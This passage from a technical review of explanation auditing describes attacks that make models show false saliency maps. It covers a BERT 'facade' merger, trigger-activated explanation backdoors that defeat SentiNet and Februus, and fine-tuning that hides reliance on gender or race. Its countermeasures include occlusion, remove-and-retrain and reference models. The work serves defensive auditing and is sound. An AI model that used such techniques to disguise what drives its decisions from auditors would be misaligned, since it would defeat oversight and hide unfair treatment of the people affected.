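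The original network determines the predictions and the facade dominates the gradients. To train the facade, Wang and colleagues minimised

−λ Σ_{j in A} a_j − H(g)

Here a_j is word j's share of the total gradient attribution, A is the set of words to highlight, and λ is 1,000. H(g) is the entropy of the facade's predictions, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

Wang and colleagues then placed the two networks' weights side by side in each layer. The original was BERT-base, a standard language model. The merged network was the same size as the larger BERT-large and ran on its code, so an auditor who looked only at the architecture would see nothing odd. They suggest shuffling the weights to hide the block structure, though they did not study concealment in depth.

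One facade highlighted the first word of the text. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which that word scored highest, before and after the merger. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Task | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
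| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Profession from a biography | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

Accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points on any of the four tasks, and the merged model made the same sentiment prediction as the original 99% of the time. A second facade, which highlighted common words such as "the", reduced question-answering accuracy more, with exact matches falling from 77.0% to 73.4%. SmoothGrad offered little protection here, so the large accuracy loss from fooling it in Heo's experiment seems to depend on the attack.

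Integrated Gradients was much less affected by the manipulation, probably because it measures a large change. The facade's output is nearly constant, so its steep slopes should largely cancel over a long path. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original sentiment model beforehand to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest on 47.8% of inputs. The same step raised the figure only to 5.6% on the sentence-pair task.

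The merger also misled two analyses that query the model on altered text, because both use gradients to select the words to alter. Input reduction keeps removing the word with the lowest gradient score until the prediction changes, and the remaining words are supposed to be the important ones. With the common-word facade, the share of common words among them rose from 22% to 62% for sentiment. HotFlip replaces the words with the highest gradients until the prediction changes. With the first-word facade, it typically wasted its first replacement. Before the merger, one replacement was enough on 31.7% of sentiment examples, and afterward a similar share needed two.

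Wang and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and a related method called Anchors "will be unaffected by misleading gradients", but they didn't test any check that doesn't use gradients. Their argument seems right for this attack, because deleting a word should change the merged model's output about as much as the original model's, provided that the facade's output also stays nearly constant on the shortened text. They expect that an attacker could fool each of those methods by other means, and they leave open whether one model could fool them all.

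Their biography classifier shows why the missing check matters. It classified people as surgeons or physicians, and its training data contained few female surgeons or male physicians, which encouraged it to rely on gender. After the merger, the average gradient score of words such as "he" and "her" fell from 15% above that of other words to 56% below it. An auditor could have tested for reliance on gender by swapping the pronouns and checking whether the predictions changed.

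### When occlusion gives the wrong answer

Redundancy is the most serious problem. In the earlier example of two interchangeable headlights, A and B, hiding A changes nothing because B is still there, and vice versa. C and D still have small effects, so the occlusion map ranks C first and D second. A correct saliency map that ranks A and B joint first has a rank correlation of −0.78 with the occlusion map. A fooled map that ranks C first, D second, and A and B tied for last matches the occlusion map's ranking perfectly.

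A deletion curve handles this case better because it keeps earlier regions covered. On this test, the order A, B, C, D does much better than random, while C, D, A, B does worse, so it is worth running both tests. Hiding parts in pairs would also find the headlights, but a map of 196 cells has 19,110 pairs.

The auditor can also start from a blank image and reveal one part at a time, which takes less compute. Either headlight alone then raises the score by 0.7. This test fails in the opposite case, where the network needs A and B together, because revealing only one leaves the score unchanged. Ordinary occlusion finds both, but their occlusion scores add up to 1.4 for a joint effect of 0.7, so the auditor should compare ranks rather than amounts. Revealing single parts also moves the image much further from the data manifold than occluding them does.

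As a compromise, Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE method uses random masks that each hide many parts at once, and averages the model's scores over the masks that leave a given part visible. If each mask hides half the parts at random, covering one headlight lowers the average score by 0.35, because the other is hidden in half the masks. RISE needs many more masks than there are parts.

Patch size also affects the result, because a small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one hides the object and its background together. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied the size, shape and infill of the patches for a network that maps floods in satellite radar images. Different settings produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps of the same prediction. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that an infill value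 can have a physical meaning in radar data. Calm water appears dark in radar images, so a dark patch may look like a flood.

An auditor who drew only one occlusion map might blame the provider for an effect of the patch size. It would be safer to draw several and see how much they differ from one another. The saliency map is suspicious if it differs from all of them by much more, but even then there can be another explanation. An unmanipulated input gradient can be close to zero for a feature whose removal would change the score a lot, because the score has levelled off and a slight change to the feature no longer moves it.

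Occlusion can also agree with a false saliency map, because its results depend on how the model behaves on masked inputs. A later section describes a loan example in which this happens.

### Manipulation that appears only with a trigger

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, fine-tuned networks to produce false saliency maps only on images with a particular trigger. The loss penalised classification errors on all images. It also penalised any change from the original network's map on ordinary images and rewarded a false map on triggered ones. One version of the attack moved the saliency to the image border, and another lowered the saliency of the pixels that originally ranked highest.

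The trigger was a popular photo filter for the bird photographs and a Moiré pattern for the chest X-rays. Moiré patterns are the faint stripes that appear when somebody photographs a screen, so a clinician could set off the manipulation by accident.

The table covers the version that moved the map to the border. The first number in each cell is the percentage of ordinary images whose map stayed correct, and the second is the percentage of triggered images whose map was successfully manipulated. Fang and Choromanska set separate thresholds for each network and type of map, so small differences mean little. VisualBackProp builds its map from the network's activations, without gradients.

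| Network and images | Grad-CAM | Input gradient | VisualBackProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | 99.4 / 99.5 | 94.6 / 79.1 | 92.1 / 99.7 |
| ResNet50, birds | 99.8 / 99.8 | 90.7 / 43.5 | 98.5 / 99.9 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | 99.9 / 83.7 | 99.0 / 75.0 | 100.0 / 94.0 |

ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 81.7% to 82.3% after the Grad-CAM attack. The input-gradient attack lowered VGG19's accuracy from 80.6% to 73.3%.

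In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) made the trigger change the prediction as well. They used small colour images, and the trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture. In their "red herring" attack, the network classifies any triggered image as an automobile and the saliency map highlights an irrelevant area. In "full disguise", the prediction changes in the same way but the map looks as it would without the square. Full disguise changed the prediction on at least 99.8% of triggered images, and accuracy on images without the trigger stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%.

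Full disguise defeated two defences, SentiNet and Februus, that rely on Grad-CAM to locate a trigger. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto clean images to see whether the predictions change. The region's overlap with the trigger was 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor but at most 0.01 for the disguised one. Februus replaces the highlighted region with generated content. This reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised one still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

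Occlusion on ordinary images cannot find any of these manipulations. The network's predictions and maps on those images are close to the original network's, so the auditor will see no unusual disagreement between the two maps. Hiding patches will not produce the trigger either, unless the infill resembles it. Larger samples help only if the trigger is reasonably common. If one image in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such image.

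On a triggered image, though, occlusion should work well. With full disguise, covering the square should bring back the original prediction, so the occlusion map would highlight the square while Grad-CAM highlights, say, a dog's head. This would take 65 queries with patches of 4 by 4 pixels. In Fang and Choromanska's attack the prediction never changes, so occlusion should still highlight the bird while the saliency map highlights the border. Neither group reports trying this, but the expected results suggest that auditors should run the check on images from actual use, particularly those behind surprising decisions, as well as on a clean test set.

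Removing features one at a time could still miss a trigger with redundant parts. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) attacked a detector of malicious Android apps. Their trigger was ten rare web addresses added to an app. The detector then passed every malicious app as harmless, and its ten highest-ranked features were almost always the harmless ones the attackers had chosen. If nine addresses are enough to set off the backdoor, removing the ten one at a time would reveal nothing.

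Other defences had mixed results. Fang and Choromanska tried Neural Cleanse, but it found nothing because it looks for triggers that change predictions, and their triggers don't. Smoothing the X-rays reduced the success rate of the Grad-CAM border attack from 83.7% to 17.5%, with some loss of accuracy, but some of the other attacks still worked. Noppel and colleagues found that an attack on one kind of map did not reliably carry over to others, but they then fooled three kinds at once by including them all in the fine-tuning. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, built a triggered attack on LIME, which queries the model without using gradients, so avoiding gradients is not a complete defence.

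### Changing a sensitive feature in a table

For a binary feature in a table, such as sex in a loan application, the auditor switches the value in each record and measures how much the prediction changes. This takes two queries per record. Shuffling the column among the records is a common alternative, but if the two values are equally frequent, about half the records keep their original value.

A gradient can be a very poor measure of a binary feature's effect. The model's output may be flat around 0 and 1 but change steeply somewhere in between, where no real record lies. The gradient is then close to zero for every record, even though switching the value changes the outcome.

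Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, trained models towards this kind of flatness. They took classifiers for four public datasets, including income and criminal reoffending, and fine-tuned them with the loss

L′ = L + (α/n) Σ_i |∂L/∂x_ij|

L is the ordinary classification loss, x_ij is the value of sensitive feature j in record i, n is the number of records, and α was 3. The penalty lowered the feature's rank under six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. In the income data, LIME placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 training records before fine-tuning and about 29 afterward.

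The predictions changed more than in most fooling attacks. Average test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, depending on the dataset and feature. The modified and original models disagreed on 7 to 19% of test records.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still used the sensitive feature, because they were more accurate than models trained with that feature held constant. But LIME also queries a model on altered records, and its results changed too, so fine-tuning may have reduced the models' real dependence on the feature as well as their apparent dependence. Dimanov and colleagues also plotted the average prediction for each value of the feature and found that fine-tuning could change this relationship considerably. Unfairness rose in some cases and fell in others.

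Switching the feature in each record and measuring the absolute change in the prediction would have shown more directly how much the predictions still depended on it. The average can hide this dependence, because gains for some people may cancel out losses for others.

The same test could show that a model relies little on a feature its saliency map ranks highly. Fang and Choromanska built a credit-default network whose map ranked sex as the most important feature when education and marital status were set to "unknown". If the attack changed only the map, switching the sex field in those records would barely affect the prediction.

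But a model that ignores the sensitive column can still treat groups differently. Dimanov and colleagues point out that it may infer gender from a marital status of "husband" or "wife". Switching only the gender entry then changes the output little, because marital status still indicates gender. The switch also creates unlikely records, such as a female husband. Switching both entries together would help if the auditor knows which features are linked.

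Dimanov and colleagues also construct a case in which a model does not use age, yet refuses the one deserving young applicant and accepts both deserving older applicants. Occluding the age column could not reveal this disparity. The auditor would have to compare the decisions for the two age groups, which requires the applicants' ages and actual outcomes but no saliency map.

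## Remove-and-retrain benchmarks

Remove and retrain (ROAR) masks the parts of each image that a saliency map highlights and trains a new network on the masked images, so that a fall in accuracy no longer reflects how unusual the images look. Because the new network is not the one the auditor suspects, ROAR measures whether the highlighted parts carry information about the correct label. A false map can highlight informative parts that the suspect network ignores. No published study appears to have run ROAR on a network fine-tuned to produce false saliency maps, so any judgement of how well it would work has to rest on evidence from ordinary networks and on reasoning.

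### The procedure and its first results

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For one kind of saliency map, the steps are:

1. Train a network on the original images and draw its map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
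4. Repeat step 3 until there are five trained networks, and average their accuracy.
5. Go back to step 2 and replace 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A better map should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues compared each map with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, which highlights edges in the image. Neither uses the network, so a useful map should beat both.

A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs to 0.5% after random removal of 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Roughly five-sixths of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the rest from lost information.

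The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining, so lower is better. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of several noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
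| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Two of the most common kinds of map did worse than a random ranking of pixels on all three datasets, even though nobody had tampered with the networks. Plain SmoothGrad did even worse. On Birdsnap, networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, barely below the result on intact images. Some kinds of map therefore normally do poorly on ROAR, so a poor result is weak evidence of tampering.

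Hooker and colleagues also tested keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. With 10% of ImageNet pixels kept, the input gradient scored 67.63%, random pixels 63.60% and VarGrad 53.38%. The gradient did better than random and VarGrad did worse, the opposite of the removal results. They consider keeping pixels the weaker test because most maps score within a narrow range, but the reversal still suggests that something besides faithfulness affects the scores.

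### What the retrained model can show

To check ROAR where they knew the right answer, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0

The signal z enters only the first four features, because the other entries of a are zero. The noise η enters all 16 features with different weights d, and ε adds a little more noise to each. A linear model was fitted by least squares, and the features were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without refitting, as if the order were good, but with refitting it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

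The deletion test may be right about the first result, which Hooker and colleagues count as a mistake. The 12 features contain the same noise η as the informative four, so a least-squares model can use them to subtract that noise. Removing them would then leave the noise in place, and accuracy would fall because the fitted model depended on them. A refitted model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. On this reading, the deletion test correctly shows what the fitted model depends on, and ROAR correctly shows what a model needs to predict the label.

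Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference is reasonable for an ordinary network, which tends to use any input that helps. It fails when a provider can choose which inputs a false map highlights, because the provider can choose informative ones whether or not the original model uses them.

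Later papers make the same distinction. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating how well a method finds the dataset's key features, whereas AOPC measures one particular model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), who adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, write that it can assess an architecture but not a specific trained model. Auditors nearly always need to assess a specific trained model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents a good ROAR result on CIFAR-10 as evidence about the model's own decision-making.

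### A border, a decoy and a redundant cue

Location fooling, which moves the map to the image border, is probably the easiest manipulation for ROAR to expose. On a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells, a border one cell wide covers 52 of the 196 cells, or 27%. The subject of a photograph is usually nearer the middle, so a network retrained without the border should lose little accuracy. Piland and colleagues chose the border because they assumed it was the worst case, but a provider who expected ROAR would choose a different manipulation.

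The auditor would have to look at the right removal level, because the pixels inside the frame may keep their original order even though their scores are close to zero. Once the frame is removed, the next pixels removed could be the ones that matter, and accuracy would then fall as it does for a good map.

A decoy is much harder to expose. Suppose each record has two fields, A and B. A matches the correct label 90% of the time and B 85%, their errors are independent, and the labels are equally common. The suspect model uses only B, but the provider has fine-tuned it so that its saliency map ranks A first.

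| Field removed | Accuracy of a retrained model | Accuracy of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| A, which the false map ranks first | 85% | 85% |
| B, which a true map would rank first | 90% | 50% |
| One of the two, chosen at random | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Under ROAR, the false map passes because removing A lowers accuracy more than random removal does, and the true map fails because a retrained model switches to A. Querying the suspect model without retraining gives the correct answer in both cases. Keeping the top field instead of removing it also favors the false map, because a retrained model scores 90% with A and 85% with B.

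This weakness could affect a test of Heo's income classifier. If fine-tuning moved the high scores from race to education, ROAR would remove education and retrain, and accuracy would presumably fall because education does predict income. That drop would appear to support the map, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier relied on race.

The true map fails in this example because B is redundant once A is available. The same failure happens with real data, even when nobody has manipulated the map. A review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it" still sounds positive without "great", so a retrained classifier can do well even if the original one used only that word. Madsen and colleagues found this problem in hospital records labelled for diabetes, which average over 2,000 words and repeat a lot of information. Ordinary ROAR did not show gradient maps to be faithful on those records.

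### Removing redundant features in rounds

Madsen and colleagues' remedy, Recursive ROAR, removes 10% of the words, retrains the model, computes new saliency maps from the retrained model, and uses them to choose the next 10%. If the retrained model has come to rely on a redundant word, a faithful map should rank that word highly, so that the next round removes it.

On Hooker's artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the map, recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On the diabetes records, the recursive version showed that gradient maps were faithful. The score for each result is the area between the random curve and the map's curve, divided by the largest possible area. Gradient maps scored 57.4% for an LSTM, an older kind of text network, and 57.9% for RoBERTa, a transformer.

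Masking less in each round removes redundancy more thoroughly. With Integrated Gradients on the diabetes records, RoBERTa's performance was 65% after a single round that masked about 51 words or word fragments. It was 55% after ten rounds that masked only one each, with retraining in between.

When an auditor applies ROAR recursively, only the first round uses the suspect model's map. Later maps come from models the auditor has trained, so a false map could still produce a good curve after a bad first round. The auditor would therefore have to judge the map on the first round alone, which is the same as ordinary ROAR.

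Scores also vary too much between models for a single pass mark to work. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) analyse a further problem, redundancy, in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. If any one of several pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, accuracy falls only after all of them are removed. In their example, two pixels distinguish the classes, and the second differs twice as much between classes as the first. A map that scores them 1 and 2 gets the same result as one that scores them 2 and 1. They propose shifting the whole image slightly in the direction opposite to the map, then using a diffusion model, an image generator, to return it to the data manifold. This removes the dependence on single pixels, but the auditor must trust that the generator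 changes nothing else.

### Smooth maps get better scores

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show that blurring a saliency map can improve its ROAR score. Blurring uses only the map, not the network, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network, and any improvement must have another cause.

They first prove that a saliency map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. Their example is an image with two independent binary pixels, whose label equals the first pixel. A model-side variable decides which pixel the map ranks highest. When the map ranks the second pixel highest, removing that pixel leaves the label fully predictable. A fixed ranking that always puts the first pixel on top contains no information about the model. But removing that pixel drops a retrained classifier to chance,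 so replacing every map with this ranking improves the ROAR score.

They then tested two simple operations on the maps, a Gaussian blur and a maximum filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds). Nine maps or baselines, three datasets and three removal levels gave 81 comparisons. Lower accuracy after retraining means a better score. The blur lowered accuracy in 76 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

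The likely cause is the shape of the mask. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of equal area from the bird photographs. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Removed area | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

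Neither mask depends on the network or the image's content. A network can easily use neighbouring pixels to compensate for scattered gaps, but not for a large hole. Across the unblurred maps, a measure of how much neighbouring scores differ accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. This may also explain much of the table by Hooker and colleagues, who noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other maps removed pixels spread over the image.

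An earlier experiment fits this pattern. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a detailed kind of map that scored slightly below Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 but matched it after smoothing.

The usual random baseline is therefore far too easy for a Grad-CAM map to beat in an audit. After active fooling, the map is still a compact blob but in the wrong place, and it could beat scattered pixels merely because it is compact. Even a map that highlights the image border might beat them, since the border can contain parts of objects near the edge.

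A fairer baseline would use masks of the same shape, which can be made by shuffling the maps so that each image loses the region highlighted in some other image. If accuracy falls just as far with shuffled maps, the maps' fit to their own images contributes nothing to the score. A map that highlights the border of every image would fail this comparison because shuffling would hardly change it, but the decoy would still pass.

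### Masks that reveal the label

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out, but the retrained network can still predict the side from the position of the blank. ROAR then gives the good map a poor score because accuracy stays high.

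Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For class C, mask M and masked image x′:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the auditor wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the masked image. If the removed area is filled with a special colour, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

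Information can also leak when a map treats the same feature differently in different classes. Madsen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier whose map ranks "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones. ROAR then removes "bad" from the negative reviews only, so any review that still contains it must be positive. In one of their tests, on questions about short artificial stories, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly after 60% of the words were removed.

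Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar effect in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, and call it the sign issue. A feature that two classes share may get a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. Removing features from the highest score down then deletes it from the first class but leaves it in the second, so it becomes a better clue to the class than before. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores avoids this. This fits a finding by Hooker and colleagues, whose gradient maps went from worse than random to slightly better than random once they squared the scores.

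*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a map depends only on the input, its top features cannot predict the label better than the full input does. A map drawn for the true label can break this limit on leakage. An auditor should therefore draw each map for the class the network predicts, which depends only on the input once the network is fixed. The mask may still reveal that prediction, but it can't reveal the correct label when the prediction is wrong.

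Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a map look less faithful than it is, but never more. This is true when the auditor removes the top-ranked parts, but if the auditor keeps those parts and removes the rest, leakage can make the map look more faithful than it is. For example, a provider could train a model whose map highlights the left side for one class and the right side for another, and a retrained network could then infer the class from the mask alone. Something similar happened with EVAL-X, a test that uses one model trained on randomly masked inputs, as a later section describes.

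### Variants that stay closer to the suspect model

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, which makes the mask harder to see. They found that this infill let them skip retraining without changing the results much, reducing computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, ROAD is in effect a deletion curve with a less conspicuous infill. This is an advantage in an audit because the test runs on the suspect network itself rather than a retrained one. However, smooth maps still tend to score better. In Song and colleagues' comparisons, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 cases.

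*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in an image, then replaces the highlighted parts with the same parts of the clean original instead of blanking them out. This leaves almost no visible mask, but it works only for features that the tester has planted.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model once, on images with randomly chosen parts missing, and use that copy to test every kind of map. The random masks get the model used to missing parts without giving it information about the class. To test a map, they remove a random selection of the parts it ranks highly, never more than the share removed during fine-tuning, and measure the change in accuracy.

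Their check on the method is more convincing than most because they knew the correct ranking in advance. They replaced growing proportions of a map with noise, in six steps from none to all, so each version should be worse than the one before. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when removing the highest-ranked parts first. Scores range from −1, for the correct order, to +1, for the exact reverse.

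| Dataset and map | Deletion without retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with pure noise near the top. A preference for smooth maps would have produced the opposite error. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to leakage through the masks and possibly to networks that had not finished training. When they removed the lowest-ranked parts of the images first, every test ranked the maps in the correct order on both datasets. This is another reason to run removal tests in both directions.

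However, the random errors in a noisy map are a milder fault than a decoy, which is wrong in a place the provider chose. Zheng and colleagues tested only ordinary models, and fine-tuning a copy may itself change which inputs the copy uses. In the two-field example, a copy fine-tuned on records where B is often missing could learn to use A.

Cai and colleagues restrict the change further by keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest, and retraining only the classifier's last layer. If the suspect model's earlier layers don't represent A, the new last layer can't use it, and the decoy fails. If they do represent A but the old last layer didn't use it, the decoy may still pass.

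This version gave more consistent rankings than ROAR. On three small image datasets, every gradient-based map scored worse than random under ROAR, and Integrated Gradients came last on one dataset and first on another. With the keep-based tests, Integrated Gradients was always best. Cai and colleagues treat this as a success because there are theoretical reasons to prefer that method. Agreement with theory is a weaker standard than agreement with Zheng's known order. On ImageNet, with the SwinT transformer, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random.

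### The cost in training runs

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on three datasets at five levels, both removing and keeping the top pixels. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 modified datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. An audit of one kind of map would take 25 runs for the map, 25 for a random baseline and five on intact images. Adding a baseline with masks of the same shape would take another 25, bringing the total to 80.

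The auditor also needs a map for every training image, about 1.3 million for ImageNet. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad used 15 gradients per map, which comes to about 20 million gradients. Deletion curves for 1,000 images take about 1.1 million queries, including random baselines, which is fewer than one pass through the training set would take.

Cai and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the last layer, with 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training time, was 100 times faster than full retraining. All these methods, except ROAD when run without retraining, still require training data, which a provider may refuse to share.

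Running ROAR on a fooled network would be practical with a small dataset. Song and colleagues trained each of their networks for 50 epochs on a single consumer graphics card. With their three removal levels and five repeats, comparing the original network's maps, the fooled network's maps and a shuffled set would take 45 training runs. The comparison would be most informative if it included a decoy as well as a border, since ROAR should fail on the decoy.

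## Comparison with reference models

An auditor can compare the suspect model's saliency maps with those of a reference model on the same inputs. This should work well if the reference is the suspect model from before the fine-tuning. With any other reference, the auditor has to choose between many false alarms and many misses, because honestly trained models of equal accuracy often have quite different maps. Comparing how the models respond to the same changes in the input is more informative.

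### Where a reference could come from

The model from before the fine-tuning is the best reference because it differs from the suspect model only in what the fine-tuning changed. Usually only the provider has it, although an auditor can download it if the provider started from a published network. Otherwise the auditor has to trust the provider to supply the real one. A dishonest provider could instead supply the fooled network with a little noise added to its weights. When Heo and colleagues added such noise, the maps stayed misleading, so the fake reference's maps would probably match the suspect model's.

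Sibling models are trained with the same architecture, data and settings as the suspect model, but a different random seed. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. The provider can train siblings easily, and so can a regulator with the power to demand the code and data. Each sibling requires a full training run.

An auditor without that power can train their own models for the same task, using whatever data and architecture they have. These models don't depend on the provider's honesty, but they differ from the suspect model in more ways than sibling models do.

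### How much honest models disagree

The false-alarm rate depends on how much the maps of sibling networks normally disagree. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) measured this on networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The researchers trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random initial weights, and drew 12 kinds of map. All the networks were accurate, but for most kinds of map the average correlation between siblings' maps was only 0.41 to 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a more detailed gradient map, had the lowest correlation, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82.

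SmoothGrad therefore looks like the best choice for this comparison, but some of its consistency may come from the electrocardiogram rather than the network. When Arends and colleagues replaced all of one network's learned weights with random ones, its SmoothGrad maps still correlated somewhat with the originals. Maps that hardly depend on the model would produce few false alarms, but they would also miss real differences.

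*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) compared the five features with the highest input gradients in pairs of models. The table gives the average percentage of those five that a pair shared. The last column provides a baseline by comparing the same model's maps for two different records.

| Data | Different seeds | Training sets differing by one record | Same model, different records |
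|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83% | 89% | 46% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| German credit risk | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Epileptic seizures | 12% | 25% | 14% |

Two unmanipulated income models differ in roughly one of their top five features, so if race is in a sibling model's top five but not in the suspect model's, a different seed could be the reason. On German credit risk, changing a single training record replaces about half of the top five features, so even the true original model may not match one that the provider has retrained without manipulation.

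Saliency maps for images can be just as unstable. Black and colleagues compared maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. For small photographs of clothing, two siblings' maps of the same picture scored 0.25, while one model's maps of two different pictures scored 0.50. For microscope images of colon tissue, siblings' maps scored 0.82, so an auditor can't reuse a threshold from one task on another.

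Siblings' maps can also differ systematically. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained a simple classifier to identify which of two digit-recognition networks a SHAP map came from. The networks differed only in their seeds, but the classifier was right about 97% of the time. For networks that read chest X-rays, the reported consistency corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. An auditor therefore learns very little about manipulation from training a classifier that can separate the suspect's maps from a reference's.

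Auditors whose reference model has a different architecture from the audited model should generally expect more disagreement between the maps. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two InceptionV3 networks and a DenseNet121 to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Across eight kinds of saliency map, structural similarity ranged from 0.27 to 0.84 between the two InceptionV3 networks and from 0.18 to 0.75 between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. All eight kinds were less similar across architectures. On a second task, detecting a collapsed lung, two of the eight were more similar across architectures than within one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also treats the type of model as a main cause of differing explanations between models whose predictions match.

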